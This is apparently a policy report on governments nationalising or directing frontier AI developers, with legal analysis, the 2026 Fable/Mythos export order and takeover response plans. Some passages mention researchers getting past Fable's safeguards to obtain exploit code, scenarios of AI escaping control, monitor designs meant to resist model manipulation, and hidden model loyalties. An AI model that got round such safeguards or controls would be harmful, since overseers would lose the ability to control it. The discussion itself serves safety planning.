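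The Defense Production Act covers work that a company is "capable" of doing but excludes employment contracts. The government can therefore order a model from a developer but cannot order the developer's researchers to stay and build it. The Commerce Department's regulations also let a supplier reject an order for a product it does not supply, or an order from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale.

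Both exceptions would have mattered in Anthropic's case. If the Pentagon had demanded the existing Claude without the two restrictions, it could have argued that Anthropic already sold the product, and Anthropic could have replied that the restrictions were among its regular terms. If the Pentagon had demanded a version retrained to do what Claude refuses, Anthropic could have said that it didn't supply such a product. An order to retrain a model looks much harder to defend, but the Pentagon never argued for either demand in court.

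Title VII of the act is less drastic and easier to use, and lets the government demand information from companies. In 2023, President Biden used it to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked the requirement in January 2025. Any president could reinstate the requirement within days if the act is still in force. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so a plan that depends on the act needs to record the expiry date.

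### The export-control order of 12 June

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad or releases it to a foreigner inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on one company by letter, without consultation, as it did to Nvidia over AI chips in 2022. The act also exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a company has few grounds to sue.

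Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

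The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers.

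Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the grounds for it. Testing its own product, the company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If those findings were right, the order stopped almost no hacking, because anyone could have used another model.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a small group of defenders use Mythos again but did not mention Fable in its letter (Fortune, 2026). Four days later, the department withdrew the controls altogether. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Both models were back on 1 July, after 19 days.

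In return, Anthropic added a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models, tell it quickly about serious ways around the safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The German broadcaster DW cites a letter in which Lutnick linked the end of the restrictions to such commitments.

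A binding order thus led to a much larger "voluntary" programme than the one Trump had signed on 2 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would have been difficult while investors feared that the government could turn off its models at will, a risk that other developers must have noticed.

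The order had a legal weak point that nobody tested in court. Fable's customers send it questions and receive answers, but the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. The Commerce Department's older guidance treated renting out computing power over the internet as a service, not an export. A developer with enough time and money could argue that answering questions is also a service. A developer could also reduce the damage from such an order by checking users' nationality in advance, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider such controls. With them, Anthropic might have kept serving Americans.

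### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 goes further than export controls. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block transactions in any property in which a foreigner has an interest. A frontier developer has foreign investors, customers and suppliers, so the president could freeze much of its business.

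He could not use the act to take over the company. It allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only of property belonging to foreigners involved. It also protects the exchange of information with other countries, and a developer could argue that a model's answers are information. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not authorise Trump's tariffs, which suggests that the judges will be reluctant to read new powers into it.

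### Public stakes

The Trump administration has already taken stakes in companies in other industries. In August 2025, it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants that Congress had approved, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Earlier that year, it had received a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. Although the golden share is not an ordinary investment, it gives him more control over US Steel than the government has over Intel. A developer offered a government investment should therefore examine the veto rights before the size of the stake.

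Government stakes in AI developers have only been talked about. Trump was interested in discussing them with the industry's leaders, according to Puresource News, an obscure site whose report should be treated with some caution. The price would be an obstacle. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so a 10% stake would have cost about $97 billion, 11 times as much as the Intel stake, and there were no comparable grants to convert into shares. The government could instead ask for shares in return for a licence or a contract. This would formally be an agreement, but the company might feel it had little choice.

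### Direction of training, and the bills in Congress

No current American law clearly lets an official decide how a developer trains its models. Three proposals from late 2026 would begin to change that. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues:

- **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff): developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
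- **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan): independent organisations would check models, with no binding federal safety standards.
- **SAFE AI Act** (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy): government evaluators would work inside the companies, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to letting the government direct training. It would let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow about 23-fold in that time. The halting power therefore matters most for a contingency plan.

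The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The department would have to develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

The bill would have officials think about nationalisation before a crisis, as a contingency plan should, but it would not authorise the government to take over anything. The trigger needs work because the bill doesn't specify who would judge whether superintelligence seemed likely, or on what evidence.

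The bill's other provisions would have more immediate effects. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in the testing and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would pay at least $1 million a day. The minimum penalty comes to about $365 million a year, less than 0.04% of Anthropic's May valuation, so the deployment ban is the stronger deterrent. But a developer could still use the model internally. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* calls the bill a great first step but objects that it requires no disclosure before training or internal use.

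Bills introduced in this Congress lapse if they have not passed by the time it ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

### Seizure and ownership

A president who wanted to seize a developer without authorization from Congress would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Fifty-five days later, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so.

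Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition property for defence, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A developer's lawyers could argue that Congress deliberately took the power away, and that a seizure would therefore fall into the weakest category.

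The ruling gives less protection to an AI developer than it gave to the steel companies. A court can return a steel mill in much the same condition as when the government seized it, but in 55 days officials could copy a developer's model weights many times, and no judge could be sure afterwards that they had deleted every copy.

Congress can nationalise a company, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", which normally means market value. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets count as property, so the requirement covers them too. Compensation for Anthropic alone might be close to a year of American military spending. Owners can usually claim the money after the takeover, so the requirement makes a seizure expensive without delaying it.

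The US government may not have to pay compensation if it orders an AI developer to stop work. In 1942, it closed the country's gold mines so that miners would move to more useful metals. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court decided that the government owed the mines' owners no compensation because it had not taken the mines for itself. The government would rely on this case if it ordered a developer to stop training, but it would have to pay if it took over the company to run it.

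The closest American precedent for a centralised project is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It gave a civilian commission ownership of nearly all nuclear materials and made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Congress had an advantage it lacks today, because the government had built the bomb and already owned the laboratories.

### China, Britain and the European Union

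The Chinese government already has several ways to control companies. A 2017 law requires them to support state intelligence work. Providers of public chatbots must pass a security assessment. A state-backed investor holds 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and has a seat on its board. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the authorities requisition civilian property if they compensate the owners. The government could therefore take control of AGI development without any new law or purchase, and foreign governments might notice only that researchers had stopped travelling or publishing.

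British ministers need Parliament's approval, but a government with a majority can get it quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Parliament took a single day to pass an act that let ministers direct the running of British Steel's furnaces while the Chinese owner kept its shares. A similar act covering an AI developer would give ministers control of staff and premises in Britain, but not of data centres elsewhere. The country's most important AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

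The European Union regulates products, and its treaties leave the ownership of companies to the member states. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses serious risks. That would remove the model from the European market without stopping its development in California. France or Germany could nationalise a company on its own territory, but neither has a leading AI developer.

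### Arguments for central control

Security is the most common argument for government control. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that start-ups cannot protect their models from foreign intelligence services, and predicts that the American government will take charge by 2027 or 2028. A single project would also give spies fewer places to attack. If three companies each have an independent 10% chance of having their best model stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 27%.

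The calculation assumes that a central project would be as hard to steal from as each company. Its model would probably be better than any of the three companies' models and would attract more spies. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs under military guard, but two of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, still leaked its secrets. A government could also provide guards, secure buildings and intelligence warnings to companies it did not own.

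Central control would end the race between American companies. This is an important advantage because a single project with no domestic rival could spend months on safety before its next training run. But merging the companies would also pool their computers. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow an intelligence explosion sixfold, which implies that tripling research computing would speed one up about 2.4 times. A merged project would be safer only if its leaders chose to use their lead to be cautious, and a president worried about China might tell them to hurry.

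Supporters also appeal to democracy. Nobody elected Amodei or Altman, and the Pentagon could fairly object to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military may carry out. But if the law permits too much surveillance, Congress can change it for every supplier, which would be more democratic than leaving the decision to Anthropic or Hegseth.

Public ownership also doesn't guarantee that the public will know how AGI development is going. The NSA's tests under the June order are classified, and according to the blogger Alex Goryachev, a White House official said that the government would not necessarily publish even the unclassified parts of the framework. Anthropic, a private company, made redactions but let METR publish an assessment of its progress.

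### Arguments against central control

The main objection is that central control would give too much power to whoever runs the government. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought tentatively conclude that centralising development would be a mistake, largely for this reason. With several developers, a company can refuse an order, its staff can leave for a rival, and outsiders can compare one model with another.

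Events in 2026 strengthen this objection. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the government had owned the company, there would have been no dispute, because nobody there could have refused the Pentagon.

A state project could also provoke other countries. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that China would not wait for such a project to succeed and might sabotage it. China can already see American companies racing to build AGI, but it could more easily mistake a military project for preparation for war. An attack on a government site is also more likely to start a war than an attack on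 a company's site.

Central control could drive away the people who know how to build AI. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models for more than two weeks. A secret project would probably exclude many foreign employees permanently, and would lose other staff who did not want to work for the military. Some might move to laboratories abroad. The government could raise salaries, but it could not quickly replace a team that had trained several generations of models.

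A takeover would also damage trust abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British customers lost the model along with everyone else three days after it came out. An episode like that gives a foreign hospital or bank reason to keep a second supplier. If the government took full control, it might look for one outside the United States, which would weaken the American lead the takeover was meant to protect.

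The government could get most of the benefits of central control without taking ownership. Congress could set security standards for every frontier developer, have the government help developers meet them, and give a regulator the power to halt training across the industry. That would slow the race without putting every model under one chain of command. Ownership would make more sense if developers repeatedly evaded such orders, or if foreign spies kept stealing models despite the government's help.

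### Signs of escalation

The signs below would suggest that a government was moving towards a stronger form of control. Most come from the American cases and laws described above.

| Move towards | What outsiders could see | What the developer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement pressure | Officials attack a developer's terms of use | Draft contracts that demand "all lawful purposes" |
| Export-control order | Officials claim that a model's safeguards have failed | A request to withdraw a model voluntarily; questions about foreign users and staff |
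| Compelled contract | Officials describe a model as essential to national defence | An order with a defence priority rating; demands for data on computing power |
| Equity stake | A budget request or a new public investment fund | An offer that links shares to a licence or contract |
| Direction of training | Congress passes a halting or licensing power | Officials on site who ask to approve training runs |
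| Ownership or a centralised project | A very large appropriation; researchers stop publishing | Mass applications for security clearances; orders to move model weights to government sites |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. Government evaluators inside a company are part of ordinary oversight if they only test models and report what they find, but the relationship has changed if one of them can veto a training run. A priority rating on a small order may also be routine, since the Pentagon puts such ratings on many contracts every year.

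How much warning a developer gets depends on the form of government control. A purchase needs money from Congress, which usually takes months of public argument. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was public for weeks before Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. In June, the only warning was probably private. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. A developer that receives such a request should assume an order could follow the same day.

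## Prepared responses to a government takeover

Anthropic had to act on the June directive the evening it arrived. A developer facing a takeover order might have as little time, so it should decide beforehand what it would accept and what it would fight. The example response below uses invented details, and no developer or government has adopted it.

Suppose one Friday evening in March 2027, the US government orders a leading developer to put its frontier training under federal direction. A federal official must approve every large training run. Foreign nationals must stop using or working on the newest models immediately. Within 14 days, the developer must copy those models' weights to a government site. The company keeps its owners and its other business. The order has no expiry date and cites several laws, none of which clearly authorizes the government to direct training.

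| When | Developer | Employees and outside researchers | Government | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Verify the order, pause the frontier run, cut off the people the order covers, keep older models running | Keep monitoring the models; sign nothing new | Name one official in charge | Move essential services to other models |
| First week | Obey what a court could reverse, contest the transfer of weights, propose terms | Agree on shared conditions for joining | Accept interim safety rules; tell allies and China what the order covers | Ask for evidence of the project's purpose |
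| First three months | Hand over control in stages, each with a safety case | Join, advise or stay independent | Get a law through Congress or let the order lapse | Negotiate access, inspections or a joint project |

### The developer

The general counsel first confirms with a known official that the order is genuine, because forging one would be an easy way to steal a model. The head of training then saves the current state of the frontier run and pauses it. Continuing would be risky because the order removes some of the people who monitor the run. If 12 people monitor it in three shifts of four, and the order removes five who are foreign nationals, the remaining seven cannot fill even two shifts. The developer should tell officials in writing that it has preserved everything and explain why it paused the run, or they may mistake the pause for sabotage.

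The developer also needs to know in advance which staff and users an order would cover. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies that use AI to check for agents, coding tools and automated workflows that may send requests to a restricted model, as well as direct logins. It also recommends recording when access stopped and which model replaced the restricted one. A developer should trace how its own systems use its models. If its newest model helps to monitor the training of the next one, a careless cut-off could disable the monitoring. Customers can move to an older model, as Anthropic's could in June, but a hospital should test the replacement before an order comes.

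By Monday, the chief executive and the board must decide which of the letter's demands to comply with, negotiate or challenge in court. The developer should obey those that a court could later reverse, such as the approval of training runs, while stating that it disputes them. It should contest the transfer of weights, which a court could not reliably undo.

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the first relief took about a month, which would be too late for a 14-day deadline, so the developer's lawyers should have a request for an emergency ruling ready before any order arrives. Meanwhile, the developer can offer to keep the weights where they are, under government guard, with a lock that prevents copying unless an official and the developer both use their keys. If the judge won't intervene and the government rejects the offer, the developer should normally hand over the weights with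 a full account of the model's known misbehaviour. Otherwise officials might seize the site without the people who understand the model.

Developers have already made public offers that could start the negotiations. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would let the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests, while OpenAI's framework gave its evaluator no such power. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios, reports that OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people.

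A developer such as Anthropic, whose chief executive has asked for a government veto over training, cannot easily object in principle to state authority. But the power to stop a training run is much narrower than the power to order one. The developer should offer to accept a veto if officials give up their claim to order new runs.

### Employees and outside researchers

Researchers will still have bargaining power after the company surrenders the weights, because the government cannot easily force them to work. Officials could replace one researcher who refused to join, but would struggle to replace forty who ran the training together. In the first week, the staff could agree on a few conditions, such as the right to halt a run, and refuse new contracts that omit them.

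Joining a government-run project in the hope of gaining influence later is risky. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee consulted four physicists but gave them no vote. Many of the project's other scientists disagreed with the panel about using the bomb against Japan, and the government used it anyway. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* argues that scientists have considerable influence and a responsibility to match. The responsibility is real, but their influence depends on acting together and early. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat quit by himself in 1944, the project continued.

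AI company staff would want different things from a government takeover. According to Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. Those who want to stop might welcome a takeover that halted training and quit if the government ordered faster training.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting independent experts from organisations such as METR and Redwood Research to oversee a centralised project. But if all their specialists joined, nobody outside could check the project's judgement. Each organisation could instead lend a few people for a fixed term and keep the rest independent, without taking money from the project. Experts who have only an advisory role should ask for the right to tell Congress when officials reject their advice.

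### The government

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard) compares frontier developers to heavy industry because they control so much land, electrical capacity and computing equipment. The government has long experience of redirecting physical resources, but much less of judging whether it is safe to continue training a half-trained model. It should therefore keep the developer's safety team in place and start no new training run in the first week.

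Expertise takes longer to acquire than equipment. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy under which the United States would build regulatory expertise and "break-glass plans" for crises before it knows which path AI will take. A government that did this would have people ready to send to the developer at short notice.

Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, would be an obvious choice to run a takeover. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and critical infrastructure providers, as well as AI companies. Consulting that widely would be useful in a takeover, but Clayton also runs the intelligence agencies.

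Hastings-Woodhouse wants the people who track China's progress to be separate from those who build AGI, because the builders have a reason to exaggerate the threat. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. If Clayton ran the AGI project, he would oversee both groups.

### Safeguards for a centralised project

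Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralised project is a good idea. Her proposals, which draw on interviews with experts, make it easy to stop training and hard to restart it:

- **Escalation of warnings:** Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. The board, senior officials, auditors and risk monitors all receive the reports.
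- **Dissent channel:** Three experts outside an employee's chain of command review a safety concern. A surrogate can present the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee can appeal.
- **Halts:** Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run through a single duty officer. Longer pauses need increasingly senior approval, and the board has the final say. The president can also order a halt.
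- **Checkpoints:** Technical teams need the board's approval before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal use and before a model gains new permissions. Each time, they must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low.
- **Board:** Civilian experts have legal authority to approve or forbid training and internal use. They do not decide military or diplomatic strategy.
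- **Audit:** One team checks whether the project follows its rules and whether its safety methods work. Another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

How well these rules work depends on small details, such as the reporting threshold. If effective compute grows tenfold, a rule requiring a report at every doubling produces three reports, while one requiring a report at every sixfold increase produces only one. Urgent warnings need a faster route. The American CRITIC system, which carries urgent intelligence to the president, cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than an hour in its first year.

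The duty officer has no contact with the model, so the model cannot manipulate the one person who can stop it. A saboteur could abuse the right to halt training, but this would cause little delay if senior staff reviewed every halt within an hour. If each of 300 employees had a 1% chance each year of calling a mistaken halt, the project would lose about three hours a year.

The checkpoints are more demanding. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, when her report came out, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. One reason to ask for this condition early is that the officials' answer would help reveal why they took over, since those who did so to go faster would resist it.

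Many of her precedents come from nuclear power and weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. The analogy is certainly weak for inspections, because inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium but would find no physical trace of a forbidden computation. The case for letting junior staff call a halt depends less on the analogy, because Toyota also lets its assembly workers stop the line.

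### Conditions to demand at the moment of takeover

The developer should ask for conditions in the first week, because it will have less bargaining power once the government has the weights. It could reasonably demand most of the safeguards, at least as temporary measures.

| Safeguard | Available in the first week | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation of warnings | The developer's existing tests, with reports to more people | Better tests for extreme risks |
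| Dissent channel | A panel of outside experts | Stronger legal protection for whistleblowers |
| Halts by junior staff | The full procedure | Nothing |
| Checkpoints | No new run or wider use without a safety case | Methods for much more capable models |
| Binding board | An interim board that the president could dissolve | An act of Congress |
| Audit | Existing government inspectors and the developer's outside auditors | A specialised inspector general |

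Halts should come first on the list, because they need no new institution and the government also benefits from them. If the companies keep the promises to the White House that iDNES.cz reported in December, the outside auditors should exist by March 2027.

The board is the hardest safeguard to obtain. Congress created a partial model, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, in a defence bill for 1989. It has up to five Senate-confirmed experts, no more than three of them from one party. The Energy Department can reject its recommendations, but Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI board to have binding powers and to require a supermajority for the riskiest decisions. If resuming training required four of five votes, any two members could block it.

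Wiblin thinks supermajorities in Congress may already support whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reports and "kill switches". He does not list a binding board among them, but he suggests using must-pass bills, as Congress did for the nuclear board. The developer could ask for an interim board, set up by executive order, and for the takeover to lapse after 90 days unless Congress makes the board permanent. The president could still revoke the order, but would have to do so openly.

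### Other designs for the project

Even with good internal rules, a project could give its leaders too much power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. It also suggests restricting the project's rights to make money, advertise, invest in media companies or lobby. These measures would spread the benefits more widely, but the government could reverse them at any time. A single project would also lack the competition that discourages private developers from withholding their best models. Forethought has yet to see a plan robust enough to stop a project from ignoring its limits once it has become very powerful.

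If automated AI researchers make development 30 times as fast, Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that human reviewers may need to put in at least 30 times as many hours. She therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up. An interim agreement could set the limit at the pace of development on the day of the takeover, although that pace would be harder to measure than the limit would be to state.

The project could also belong to several countries. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English, although the research group presents it as unfinished. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reports that Altman has described three possible outcomes to his staff: an international agency could inspect developers, the big laboratories could merge into a body like the physics centre CERN that supplied models to member countries, or one developer could become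 powerful enough to deny computing power to the others. A national takeover could lead to a merger under international control, but only if the government were willing to share what it had seized.

### Other states

America's allies would first want to know whether their hospitals, banks and armed forces could keep using the developer's models. Nobody could promise them an answer on the first day, so they should already have tested alternatives. In the following week, they could ask the US government to guarantee continued access and to explain whether it had taken control for safety, for military use or to speed up AI development. They would have more influence if they asked together. Over three months, they could offer money, computing power or experts in return for seats on an international board.

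China might react to an American takeover by speeding up its own work, centralising it or trying harder to steal American model weights. Forethought also considers attempts to slow the Americans down, such as a blockade of Taiwan. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) expects Beijing to interpret close ties between American developers and their government as evidence of containment. But it argues that China has less need to seize its own developers because it can already steer them by other means, and that a blunt takeover could drive away their best researchers. China is therefore more likely to tighten its control over its developers than to take them over.

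The US government could reduce the danger by telling China in the first week what the order covers and that training has paused. China would want proof. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a verification project in an Energy Department laboratory, outside the secret AGI project, so that other countries could help develop the methods. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a good precedent. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union, still rivals, tested ways to monitor each other's nuclear explosions.

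### Whether to resist, shape or welcome a takeover

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer urges Americans to resist a takeover, arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, would welcome public ownership because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Thierer is right to be suspicious of such a familiar argument, but it could be correct this time. Ackerman's concern about owners who answer to no one applies equally to government officials.

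In *Soft Nationalization*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expect a more gradual process, in which the US government adds one form of control after another as its security concerns grow and takes full ownership only as a last resort. They argue that developers are too valuable and too closely tied to the rest of the economy for an easy takeover. One reader replied that a government sufficiently worried about superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. The events of 2026 fit the gradual account better, although no government has yet been that worried.

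If the government takes control in steps, a developer that focuses on avoiding state ownership could lose control of its training while still privately owned. It has more to gain from shaping each step. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push the government to take more control: a dangerous new capability, a major development that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock. The developer can do the most to prevent the second, by promptly reporting its training runs and incidents.

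Forethought also favours shaping centralisation over trying to bring it about or prevent it, since it is very uncertain whether centralisation would be better. This is the most sensible default for a developer, which could request a right to halt, independent audits and an expiry date. These terms would improve a well-meant takeover, and if the government refused them, the developer would have grounds to resist a bad one.

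### Testing the response on four variants

The table tests the main steps on four different takeovers.

| Step | Secret order | Equity stake only | After an accident | Leaders seeking personal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the order or offer and record every demand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Let junior staff halt training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Require two keys to copy weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
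| Preserve safety records for a lawful overseer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pause the frontier run | Yes | No need | Yes | Yes |
| Tell the public and other states | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obey first and dispute later | Yes | No order to obey | Yes | No |

A secret order would stop the developer from explaining the pause to most of its staff. If nobody on the safety team had a security clearance, lawyers and executives would have to make technical decisions alone. The developer should therefore have someone with a clearance for every role in the response, including outside counsel and a safety researcher. These people could still use a closed court hearing, an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Outside evaluators might notice only that they had lost access, so they should announce in advance when their next report is due.

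**An equity stake** would change the government's incentives without giving it direct control of training. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposal for OpenAI to donate shares to a public fund. China has reportedly considered taking stakes in its own leading companies (Zhang, 2026, *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*). If a government owned a $97 billion stake and a safety pause cut the share price by 10%, the government would lose $9.7 billion on paper. The developer should ask that the government's shares be non-voting and that its regulator not answer to the officials who manage those shares.

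**After an accident**, the government would have its strongest case for acting quickly, and the developer would find it hardest to argue that it should be trusted. The developer should help contain the model at once and give investigators a copy if they need one. The two-key rule allows this because both sides can agree to it. The developer should contest only demands unrelated to the accident, such as a demand for models to use in military operations. It should also insist on an expiry date, since a frightened Congress might not set one.

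A takeover by **leaders seeking personal power** would be the hardest case, because they could appoint the board, dismiss the inspectors and claim that every halt was sabotage. The developer should respond by refusing to transfer weights or restart training, and by taking its evidence to the courts and Congress. Staff could refuse to work. Forethought warns that a single project would also make it easier to hide secret loyalties in a model, with fewer outside experts to find them. Hastings-Woodhouse tells the project to plan for an internal coup, but her report does not cover the wider problem of concentrated power, so her safeguards are not enough by themselves.

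The developer may not know on Friday evening which of these cases it faces. It should start with the four steps that work in all of them and look closely at any demand to drop one of those steps. An official may have a good reason for wanting a copy of the weights, but needs a much better reason for wanting the ability to copy them without anyone else's agreement.

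## Prepared responses to loss of control, theft and a rival's breakthrough

A developer knows when it has received a takeover order, but it may not know for days that a model has escaped its control or that a spy has copied the model's weights, and the first clue may come from somebody else. A prepared response to these emergencies therefore has to start with finding out what happened.

### From detection to recovery

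Emergency plans in most fields follow roughly the same sequence. The table breaks it into seven steps and suggests an owner for each.

| Step | What the owner has to settle | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Has a model done something nobody authorised, or has someone taken it? | Developer's monitoring team |
| Classify | How bad is it, and how much worse could it get? | A duty officer outside the research and product teams |
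| Escalate | Who else has to decide, and how soon? | The same duty officer |
| Contain | What should be cut off or shut down? | Developer's head of infrastructure; a government agency for other companies' computers |
| Notify | Who could be harmed, and who could help? | General counsel |
| Recover | Is it safe to switch things back on? | Head of safety, with an outside evaluator's agreement |
| Learn | Why did it happen, and why did nobody notice sooner? | Outside investigators |

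The steps overlap. If the general counsel waits for containment to finish before notifying anyone, possible victims can't protect themselves in the meantime. The duty officer needs the power to escalate without asking permission, because an executive with a launch the following week has a reason to consider the event minor.

China's Emergency Response Law sets out a version of this sequence in four phases: preparing for and preventing emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues explain that a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025, which define four levels of severity and ten categories of incident. Under the guidelines, companies should monitor their services continuously and assess their own responses after an incident.

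China therefore has a common vocabulary for AI emergencies, which American developers and agencies lack. But Zhang and colleagues find that its current measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. The guidelines are also written for companies that offer AI services, so they may not cover a model that escapes during testing. Companies that investigate themselves may also overlook their worst mistakes.

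American planning was less developed at the start. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined three emergencies in *AI Emergency Preparedness*: an AI that escapes control, a foreign thief who steals a model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. In the first scenario, some of the developer's employees can see the danger but don't know whom in government to call. The researchers recommended a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, auditors inside the companies, and a clear division of duties among agencies.

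Two years later, outside evaluators and a government reporting system are on the way, but the Super Intelligence Force has not yet decided which agency does what.

### How the loss-of-control plans compare

Researchers have written more about responding to loss of control than about the other emergencies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND paper by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. According to Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, another RAND paper from that year, *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started* by Boudreaux and colleagues, concentrates on the institutions that have to exist first. Gruetzemacher builds on severity levels that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo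 Research drew up in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

| Plan | Severity levels | Roles | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | No agreed level for an emergency | Developers write and rehearse escalation protocols; governments set a shared definition and consider compulsory reporting | No trigger |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, Bounded and Strict loss of control | Policymakers and developers restrict where AI works and what it may do | Concentrates on prevention |
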